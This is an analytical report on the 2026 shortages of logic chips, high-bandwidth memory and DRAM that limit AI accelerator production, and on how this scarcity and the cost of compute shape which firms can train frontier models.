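TSMC has expanded, but not fast enough to meet demand. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it shipped about 133,000 3-nanometre wafers a month at the end of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, its capacity was 160,000 to 175,000 a month and still fell short, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

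In October Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC was building. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) also reports that 3-nanometre chips brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, up from 28 per cent at the end of 2025.

New plants will take time because TSMC must finish a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, before it can install machines. It expects its second Arizona plant to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027 and an additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, to follow in the first half of 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). At a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December 2026, Wei joked that he had no more wafers to give his customers, and AMD's chief executive,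 Lisa Su, then asked him for more, Ifeng's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026) reports. Wei also said that suppliers are not delivering enough machines and that this now holds back TSMC's expansion, according to Eastmoney's *台积电魏哲家* (2026).

### Logic or memory in late 2026

Analysts disagree about which input now limits the number of accelerators. Chiam and colleagues ranked logic first and described packaging as tight but easing. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from mid-2026, argues that the limit moved from packaging to the allocation of HBM. Nvidia had approved all three memory makers for HBM4 by June, but its supply from each was still limited.

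Packaging is also still scarce. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that all three were in short supply. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of logic wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines without chips would earn nothing. Because TSMC expands the two steps together, it will tend to run short of both at about the same time.

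According to the same source, TSMC could make logic for about 700,000 more Rubins, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7s, if phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers. But a Rubin carries as much memory as a B300, so the extra Rubins would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM. That is a little under 5 per cent of the HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues expected for 2026, and the memory makers had already sold their output. More logic would therefore yield few extra accelerators unless the chip designers also found more memory.

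Inventory data would show which component limits production, because stocks of the other would build up. Nvidia reports the total value of its raw materials but not how much of it is HBM, so outsiders cannot apply this test reliably. The evidence for 2026 is consistent with logic and HBM being nearly equal limits, with logic probably tighter for designers that have secured their memory and HBM tighter for those that have not.

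### Electric power

Electric power can limit how many accelerators their owners can use, though not how many manufacturers can make. The number of working accelerators is the smaller of the number installed and the number that the available power can run.

Chiam and colleagues' figures imply HBM demand of roughly 4.3 billion gigabytes in 2026, enough for 15 million B300 accelerators if all of it went into them. At up to 1,400 watts each, they would draw about 21 gigawatts, not counting cooling and networking. A large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt. The real figure will differ, because the mix of chips is different and few of them run at full power all the time, but the calculation shows why power is a serious candidate for the limiting component.

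Chiam and colleagues list data-centre power among the limits of earlier years and say that the industry has since entered a "silicon shortage phase". According to them, the large cloud companies would spend even more if they could get the chips. They also report rising rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. These prices are limited evidence of a chip shortage, because the rent covers both the chip and its place in a powered building, and a shortage of either would raise it.

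Orders are more informative, because companies that could not power the accelerators they already had would have a reason to postpone buying more. Yet in December 2026 TSMC's customers were still asking for wafers it did not have. Some may be ordering for buildings that will be ready only in a year or two, so this does not rule out a power shortage at particular sites. But accelerators, unlike grid connections, are easy to move. If one company's building is late, Nvidia can sell the chips to another company that has power, and total use falls only when no buyer has spare power.

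Electricity could still become the limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and more efficient chips offset only part of the extra demand for electricity. The new plants in Arizona and Tainan will not relieve the logic shortage before 2027. If memory supply grows as well, owners will need grid connections and generators for many more accelerators at once.

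## Why the memory shortage persists

In a shortage, buyers cannot get as much as they want at the going price, so sellers have to ration. If DRAM cost five times as much as last year but everyone willing to pay that price could get it, memory would be expensive but not in shortage. A shortage also differs from a bottleneck. If the price of HBM rose until demand matched supply, the shortage would end, but the supply of HBM might still limit how many accelerators the industry could make.

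By this definition, memory is in shortage. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that SK Hynix sold its entire 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for its main memory products. Micron can meet only about half to two-thirds of near-term AI demand, according to Particle.news' *AI Memory Shortage Deepens as Micron Sells Out Through 2026*. Herbst's (2026) *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* reports that the chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, told investors in November that the company could not get enough memory under its contracts. It was buying the rest on the spot market, for immediate delivery, at 30 to 50 per cent above the contract price.

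Sellers could end the rationing by charging more, and they have already raised prices sharply for ordinary DRAM. A 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard for servers and PCs, cost $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to Herbst. HBM prices adjust more slowly because the three makers set them once a year. Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Much of the HBM sold in 2026 was therefore sold at prices set before the shortage.

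### Why HBM takes so many wafers

Memory makers produce HBM and conventional DRAM on the same lines, so the two compete for wafers. HBM takes three times the wafer area of conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close*. Sean (2026) reports in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* that TrendForce puts the ratio at three to four for the same output.

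High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs more silicon than ordinary memory to store the same amount of data, partly because the vertical wires through each die and the circuits for its very wide connection take up space that would otherwise store data. Stacking the dies also wastes silicon. If each step that adds a layer succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 89 per cent of twelve-layer stacks work (0.99¹²), and a failure can waste a dozen dies that were mostly good. At 98 per cent per step, only 78 per cent of stacks work. Makers also lose more dies early in each new generation, before they have tuned the process.

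TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) contains figures that allow a check on the ratio. It estimates that HBM takes 22 per cent of the three makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 but yields only 9 per cent of the bits. Ordinary DRAM gets the other 78 per cent of wafers and yields 91 per cent of the bits, so:

(91 ÷ 78) ÷ (9 ÷ 22) ≈ 2.9

The same calculation gives about 2.5 for the end of 2025, when HBM took 18 per cent of wafers for 8 per cent of the bits. Rounding the shares could account for part of the increase. But Edaily's *증설해도 증산 한계…K칩, 2030년에도 귀한 몸* (2026) also reports that each more advanced generation of HBM yields less memory per wafer, so a new plant adds less output than its size suggests.

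### What the switch does to total output

Let *s* be the share of wafers that goes to HBM and *r* the number of wafers HBM needs for the output of one ordinary wafer. Compared with a plant that makes only ordinary DRAM, total output is:

total output = (1 − s) + s ÷ r

TrendForce expects *s* to rise from 22 to 30 per cent during 2027. The table shows the effect for 100 wafers when *r* is 3, counting the output of one ordinary wafer as one unit.

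| | 22 wafers to HBM | 30 wafers to HBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 78 | 70 | −10% |
| HBM | 7.3 | 10 | +36% |
| Total | 85.3 | 80 | −6% |

Eight more wafers for HBM cost buyers of ordinary memory eight units and give accelerator designers fewer than three.

Actual output will still grow, because the makers are adding wafers and fitting more bits on each. TrendForce expects total DRAM supply to rise about 24 per cent in 2027, according to Webull's *Why This Memory Chip Boom May Have More Staying Power*. Combined with the shares in the example, that leaves ordinary DRAM growing by about 19 per cent, compared with 32 per cent if HBM's share of wafers had stayed the same. (The shares are for the ends of the years and the 24 per cent is for a whole year, so both results are approximate.)

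Nineteen per cent more ordinary DRAM is too little because data centres now need it too, though it would be plenty in a normal year. According to TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026), AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, need more general-purpose processors to schedule the work. AI servers used to have one such processor for every eight accelerators, but the ratio is moving towards one for every four, and each processor comes with its own DRAM. CSIS expects data centres to take roughly 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026.

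### Ordinary DRAM now earns more

In January, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) explained the switch to HBM by its higher profit margins. TrendForce calculates that this advantage ended in the first quarter of 2026, when DDR5 for server modules overtook HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability.

The gap has probably widened since. At $48 for 16 gigabits, DDR5 costs $3.00 a gigabit, while TrendForce puts the average price of HBM in 2026 at $1.67. An ordinary wafer also holds three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, so at these prices it would earn more than five times as much. Large customers may pay less for DDR5 than Team Group does, which would make the true gap smaller. But full-year figures also suggest that HBM earns less per wafer. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) gives an estimate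 of $54.6 billion for the 2026 HBM market, and TrendForce forecasts $618.7 billion for all DRAM. HBM would therefore bring in about 9 per cent of DRAM revenue from about a fifth of the wafers.

The makers still have reason to keep producing HBM because they have contracts to fulfil and expensive stacking lines to fill, and they do not want to lose Nvidia to a competitor. But at the end of June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described South Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing the conversion of its lines to HBM4 and giving more capacity to ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects the makers to divide their wafers according to the HBM prices they can get. Accelerator designers now compete for wafers with buyers of ordinary memory, which is the main reason HBM prices are about to jump.

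### The price of HBM4 in 2027

Press reports often give the price rise as 121 per cent, but they differ on which prices that figure covers. 박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, says TrendForce's September forecast of 121 per cent was for the average price of all HBM. Hart, citing the Korea Economic Daily, applies the figure to HBM4 contracts and says a 36-gigabyte stack could go from about $600 to roughly $1,300, a rise of 117 per cent. In November TrendForce published prices per gigabit that fit both accounts.

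| | 2026 | 2027 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HBM, average per gigabit | $1.67 | $3.70 | 122% |
| HBM4, per gigabit | at least $2.05 | $3.00–5.50 | 46–168% |
| HBM4, 36-gigabyte stack | $600 | $1,300 | 117% |
| HBM4 for one Rubin (eight stacks) | $4,800 | $10,400 | 117% |

A 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits, so $600 a stack is $2.08 a gigabit and $1,300 is $4.51. The $1,300 price agrees with Now Finance's *三星新一代HBM4報價 較現行旗艦晶片高逾2倍*, which reports that Samsung is asking between $4.50 and about $5 a gigabit for 2027, about three times the price of the previous generation, HBM3E.

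Nearly all of the rise in the average HBM price comes from higher prices for the same memory, rather than from customers moving to the more expensive HBM4. If HBM4 costs $2.05 in 2026 and the average is $1.67, older HBM costs about $1.50. TrendForce expects HBM4 to grow from 31 to 51 per cent of shipments. At constant prices, this shift would raise the average by only 7 per cent, to $1.78.

Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks, so the increase of $700 a stack adds $5,600 to its cost. Nvidia may pay somewhat less. *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026) reports that the investment bank Cantor heard at a trade fair in August that SK Hynix had set its HBM4 price at $32 a gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD. At $32 a gigabyte, the memory for a Rubin costs about $9,200, or $4,400 more than in 2026.

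Designers are responding by putting less memory in each chip. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia had planned to use twelve-layer stacks of the improved HBM4E in its Rubin Ultra accelerator, but is also evaluating eight-layer stacks and plain HBM4. The same number of DRAM dies makes 50 per cent more eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones. The number of data lines does not depend on the number of layers, so an accelerator with eight-layer stacks has less capacity but the same bandwidth. An eight-layer stack costs 10 to 20 per cent more per gigabyte, because the cost of the bottom die is spread over less memory. At 2027 prices, switching to eight layers would still save roughly $2,100 to $2,800 on an accelerator with eight stacks.

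Cantor's contacts said Nvidia was interested in smaller stacks because it could not get as much memory as it wanted and was trying to protect shipments of about 15 million chips. Some investors instead took that interest as a sign of weakening demand. TrendForce says Nvidia cares more about the speed of the memory connection in this generation than about volume. Cantor's contacts and TrendForce both attribute the cut in capacity to tight supply, which suggests that memory is being allocated by rationing as well as by price.

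### Why supply responds slowly

A new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and typically takes several years to start producing, according to CSIS. The three makers can add capacity faster by converting existing lines and filling spare cleanroom space, and much of their investment has gone into doing so. In May, Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* cited TrendForce estimates that they would increase their bit output by only around 15 per cent in 2026, because they were spending more on HBM4 equipment and denser processes than on additional wafers.

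The table combines Borecraft's figures with SK Hynix's newer investment plan and TrendForce's November forecast for stacking capacity, which Sean reports.

| | Investment in 2026 | Stacking capacity by end of 2027, wafers a month | New plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | at least $30 billion | 200,000 → 260,000 | M15X in South Korea, starting at 10,000 wafers a month |
| Samsung | about $20 billion | 180,000 → 280,000 | P5 in South Korea, 2028 |
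| Micron | about $13.5 billion | no figure | Idaho, 2027 at the earliest; New York later |

SK Hynix is also planning a site in the United States. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, the company's new facilities there and in South Korea are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. Micron has broken ground on a $100 billion complex near Syracuse, New York, and has made a deal with the Taiwanese manufacturer Powerchip for extra DRAM capacity in the meantime. Samsung and SK Hynix's stacking capacity is due to grow 42 per cent. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow 50 to 60 per cent in 2027 but still fall short of demand.

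New HBM capacity adds no usable supply until customers approve the product. An accelerator designer tests a maker's stacks in its own package, and if they run too hot or too slowly, the maker has to change its process and submit new samples. According to GII Research, Samsung adjusted its HBM3E process and sent new samples before a major customer certified the stacks. TrendForce considers the timing of HBM4E approval uncertain for all suppliers. A plant that opens on schedule may therefore spend months making stacks that its most important customer will not yet buy.

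The makers are also wary of building too much. The analyst Ben Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that in the chip industry "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity". In past booms the makers all expanded at the same time, and prices collapsed when the new plants opened. A memory plant costs nearly as much to leave idle as to run, so its owner keeps producing and cuts prices to sell the output. The investor blog dariusdark, in *Stop Buying Memory Stocks*, lists busts in 1998, 2008 and 2018, the last after nine straight quarters of rising prices.

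Memory makers also profit from expanding cautiously. Suppose 10 per cent more memory on the market lowered the price by 20 per cent (both numbers are invented). The makers would sell 10 per cent more, but their revenue would fall by 12 per cent. If there were dozens of suppliers, each would expand anyway, because most of the loss would fall on the others. But three firms make over 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, so they would bear most of the loss themselves. The market researcher IDC (2026) says that the big producers are practising "deliberate supply discipline" and putting profitability ahead of volume.

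SK Hynix could afford to build more. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company had record revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion, a margin of 80 per cent. Its planned investment for the whole year, at least 40 trillion won, is less than half of that quarter's profit. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of this comes from selling a stake in another memory company. It is less certain that SK Hynix could build much faster, because cleanrooms take time to finish and equipment makers have many orders waiting to be filled.

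### Phones and computers

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of DDR5 needs eight 16-gigabit chips. At the contract prices Herbst reports, those chips cost about $70 in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. Large PC makers may have better terms, but few could absorb even half of that increase on a machine that sells for under $1,000.

IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall 16.7 per cent in 2026, and Apple has reportedly cut component orders for its iPhone 18 Pro after raising the starting price by $100. TrendForce forecasts that shipments will fall further in 2027, by 7.8 per cent for smartphones and 10.6 per cent for laptops, while server shipments grow 21 per cent. Micron has stopped selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand.

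Phone and PC makers are also fitting less memory in each device. People in the industry told Cantor that manufacturers were doing this because they could not get the memory they needed, so price alone does not explain the cuts. In June 2026, American trade associations for carmakers, telecommunications companies, retailers and makers of medical devices asked the Trump administration to address the shortage, according to CSIS. Memory is a small part of the cost of a car or a medical scanner, so these manufacturers could pay today's prices. They worry more about having to stop a production line because they cannot get enough memory.

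Cloud companies can outbid other memory buyers, though at growing expense. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage take 47 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending rises by half. The companies would then spend about 9 per cent less on everything else, including logic chips, buildings and power. The 68 per cent estimate is probably too high, because such a cut is hard to reconcile with the 54 per cent growth in AI chip shipments that TrendForce forecast in November for 2027.

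### How long it will last

In July, on the day SK Hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq, its chief executive forecast that the memory shortage would last until 2030 and be worst in 2027 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Such a forecast helps a company sell shares. It also helps a company negotiate long-term contracts, because worried customers sign sooner and accept higher prices. Team Group, whose chief executive expects no balance between supply and demand before the second half of 2028, more than doubled its share of business sales during the shortage and has just had its best quarter.

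Forecasters who do not sell memory also expect a long shortage, though most expect an earlier turning point. In February, *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026), from the research firm Gartner, predicted tight DRAM supply through 2030, with new capacity starting to make a material difference from 2028. Counterpoint's Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, also put the turning point in 2028. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising through the first half of 2027, then by at most 5 per cent a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounding its quarterly ranges gives prices at the end of 2027 that are 8 to 31 per cent higher than a year earlier.

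These forecasts are independent, but they have not been accurate. In January, analysts expected Samsung's average price for ordinary DRAM to rise 116 per cent in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Samsung said its prices rose 90 per cent in the first quarter alone, and TrendForce forecast a further rise of 58 to 63 per cent across the market in the second. TrendForce also raised its estimate of the 2026 memory market from $552 billion to $889 billion in a single revision. Since analysts underestimated how fast prices would rise, they could also fail to predict the fall.

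Plants now under construction could eventually create a glut. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026), Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, and has brought its timetable forward by more than six months. It also says long-term contracts make a gradual price decline unlikely for at least a year and a half. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and notes that earlier memory booms always ended when new supply arrived. Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (CSIS, September 2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks that the AI memory boom raises for the United States. Part of today's demand may also be hoarding, which CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* reports among both street traders and major manufacturers. Hoarders stop buying, and may start selling,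 once they expect prices to fall.

TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, however, argues that memory has become less cyclical because most HBM is no longer a commodity. Makers build much of it to customers' requirements, so they are less likely to produce it before they have a buyer. This protects HBM from oversupply better than it protects ordinary DRAM, which still accounts for most of their output.

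How long the shortage lasts depends mainly on demand. Suppose buyers want 20 per cent more memory than the makers can supply, and supply grows 24 per cent a year. The gap closes in about eighteen months if demand grows 10 per cent a year, but never closes if demand grows 30 per cent a year. Nobody can forecast AI spending well enough to choose between these cases. Hwang told investors in August that "the ultimate risk would be a downturn in AI capital expenditure", according to Webull.

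Shareholders have taken that risk seriously. At the end of October SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak, even after rising 10.9 per cent on the day it reported record results. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that data-centre construction delays and doubts about returns will slow AI spending. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could be as much as $100 billion below its forecast if American technology companies cut back. The fall in SK Hynix's shares shows that investors doubt today's margins will last, but it is weak evidence about the shortage itself, because a share price depends on many years of future profits. Investors could expect a bust in 2029 and still expect memory to be scarce in 2027.

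If AI spending does fall, memory makers will move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, which yields about three times as many bits per wafer. Returning HBM's share of wafers from 30 to 22 per cent would raise the output of ordinary memory from existing plants by 11 per cent. The extra supply would arrive just as the new plants were opening.

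## How scarcity decides who can train frontier models

While memory and logic chips are in short supply, accelerator makers cannot fill every order. How they divide their output among customers affects who can train frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

### Owning, renting and having one large cluster

"Access to compute" can mean owning accelerators, renting them, or having enough of them in one connected cluster for a frontier training run. A developer can have one of these without the others.

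SpaceX owns two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, where its AI division, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), trains its Grok models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic gained a large cluster but has less control over it than an owner would. The investor blog inter.capital reports that either company can end the contract at 90 days' notice. That is about as long as OpenAI took to train GPT-4, which was 90 to 100 days according to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025).

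Renting the same number of accelerators in small lots from many cloud companies would not be equivalent. All the accelerators in a training run work on one model and must combine their corrections to its weights after each step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, that is 2 terabytes of data, which would take 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line between two sites. The accelerators may sit idle for most of that time. A connection a hundred times faster would take 1.6 seconds, so a company that controls both sites and the fibre between them can spread a run across them. A finished model is much easier to run at scattered sites because each group of accelerators can serve its own users.

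### How many accelerators a frontier run needs

The number of accelerators follows from the size of the run and the time available:

accelerators = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, here assumed to be 40 per cent. The largest run of known size, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds, so:

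5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 H100s

The table shows how the answer changes with the chip, the arithmetic and the time.

| Operations | Chip | Arithmetic | Days | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | H100 | 16-bit | 100 | 145,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | H100 | 8-bit | 100 | 72,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | B300 | 16-bit | 100 | 58,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | B300 | 16-bit | 200 | 29,000 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ | B300 | 16-bit | 100 | 290,000 |

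The last row is a run five times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It has little data on closed models since early 2025, and some developers have probably gone well beyond Grok 4 already. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 accelerators. The formula gives 290,000 H100s or 116,000 B300s with 16-bit arithmetic, so the two estimates roughly agree.

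A developer can use fewer accelerators by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But they also delay a model's release while competitors move on to better chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer, developers will need more accelerators, or more clusters, to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

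A single frontier training run uses a small part of the world's compute. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation at the end of 2025, enough for 110 simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's. But few sites could hold even one. Lee calculated in December 2025 that the largest site, Microsoft's data centre near Atlanta, could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the time OpenAI took for one. At the usual estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, that is 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, or nearly three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

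### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that. Meta owned 2.3 million. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's total, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little.

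The ranking by use looks different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
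| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on the power capacity of its data centres, which the company disclosed as 1.9 gigawatts. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because Google and Meta also use accelerators to choose advertisements and posts. Google also rents many to outsiders, and says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

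The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip designers had sold about 20 million by then, but owners need time to install them. If installation takes three months, the five developers used 38 per cent of the compute in operation. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five used 51 per cent. Epoch AI's best guess is that they used less than half. Smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and recommendation systems probably account for much of the rest.

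The leading developers can therefore still grow by taking compute from other users. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's compute and keep growing at these relative rates. Their share after *t* years is then:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

It reaches 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. After that they could grow only about as fast as manufacturers can make accelerators, so the shortages of memory and logic would limit them directly. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive, but recent spending is consistent with it. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year.

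### How accelerators reach the developers

Most hardware is allocated long before a developer switches on a cluster. Chip designers reserve wafers and packaging at TSMC and negotiate their memory supply a year ahead. Nvidia secures most of the packaging and HBM, and a developer that uses another designer's chips depends on how much that designer could reserve.

Some customers try to enlarge the supply instead of competing for it. Epoch AI reports that large customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, but it doesn't report any completed deals. Under such a deal, the customer would take on part of the risk that worries memory makers most, which is building an expensive plant and then having no buyers. In return, the customer would normally expect first claim on the output. Only companies with billions of dollars to spare can make such an offer.

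Designing its own chips lets a company avoid Nvidia's queue and profit margin. Google still needs TSMC and the memory makers for its TPUs, but once it has the chips, it decides how many go to Google DeepMind and how many to cloud customers. Anthropic, one of those customers, is due to receive about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Broadcom between 2027 and 2031, inter.capital reports.

Developers without their own data centres mostly secure compute through long contracts. The developer promises to pay for several years, and the cloud company or landlord borrows against that promise to pay for the building and the chips. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to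 $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Suppliers also invest in their customers and lend to them. In April 2026, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $25 billion more in equity, most of it dependent on milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud within ten years, according to inter.capital. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that Broadcom is lending Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9 per cent interest to rent chips. Anthropic adds this interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so with annual compounding, each dollar borrowed grows to $1.54 in five years.

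These deals leave Anthropic dependent on its competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To reduce the risk, it has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. That protects it from a dispute with one cloud company, but much less from a shortage at TSMC or the three memory makers, which supply all four chip designers.

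### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus of November 2026, which Nolan (2026) covers in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书* that half of that, $447.5 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. According to the filing, contracts covering $213.8 billion of the total include termination rights or conditions, such as the partner first securing financing or regulatory approval. Anthropic may therefore pay less than $895.4 billion and receive less compute.

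Long contracts do not help a company that needs more compute now. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, 58 per cent of its revenue, up from 48 per cent the previous quarter. About half of that, $5.0 billion, was for short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

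Anthropic gives this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. It does not disclose the price difference, but a premium of 13 per cent on the short-term compute would already add up to that amount. The premium may well be larger, since Epoch AI found in May that rental prices for accelerators had risen about 30 per cent during the year. (The company also booked $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.)

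Anthropic could absorb the extra cost because its revenue in the quarter was $17 billion. A new developer without long contracts would have to pay the short-term price for all its compute before it had a product to sell.

### The argument from scarcity to exclusion

These facts support an argument that scarce hardware limits frontier training to a few firms:

1. A frontier model needs a training run close in size to the largest, and that size grows about fivefold a year.
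2. Its developer needs several times as much compute again for experiments and for serving users.
3. Manufacturers cannot make enough accelerators for everyone who wants them.
4. Suppliers favour customers that commit large sums for many years, and companies with their own chips serve themselves first.
5. Only a few firms can make such commitments or design such chips.

If all five hold, other developers cannot train frontier models, however good their researchers are.

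Developers need compute for more than final training runs. Those runs made up only 10 to 23 per cent of research and development compute spending at three developers that Epoch AI studied. Of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

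Much of the exclusion, however, comes from cost and would remain without a shortage. A run on 145,000 H100s for 100 days uses 348 million chip-hours, which cost about $1 billion at an assumed price of $3 an hour. If the run takes 10 to 23 per cent of the research budget, the whole budget is between $4.5 billion and $10 billion. A developer with $50 million could not afford the run even at half the hourly price. The shortage matters most to developers that could raise several billion dollars but have no long-term contracts, because they have to outbid Anthropic and OpenAI for the remaining capacity.

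The weakest of the five claims is that a frontier model needs one of the largest training runs. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five developers at the end of 2025, yet it carried out the largest known run. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which had smaller runs. The other developers had put more of their compute into experiments that improved their training methods. A developer can therefore reach the frontier with a smaller final run, but only if it can pay for the experiments. The argument still holds if the requirement is changed from one of the largest runs to a large research budget that covers both the experiments and the final run.

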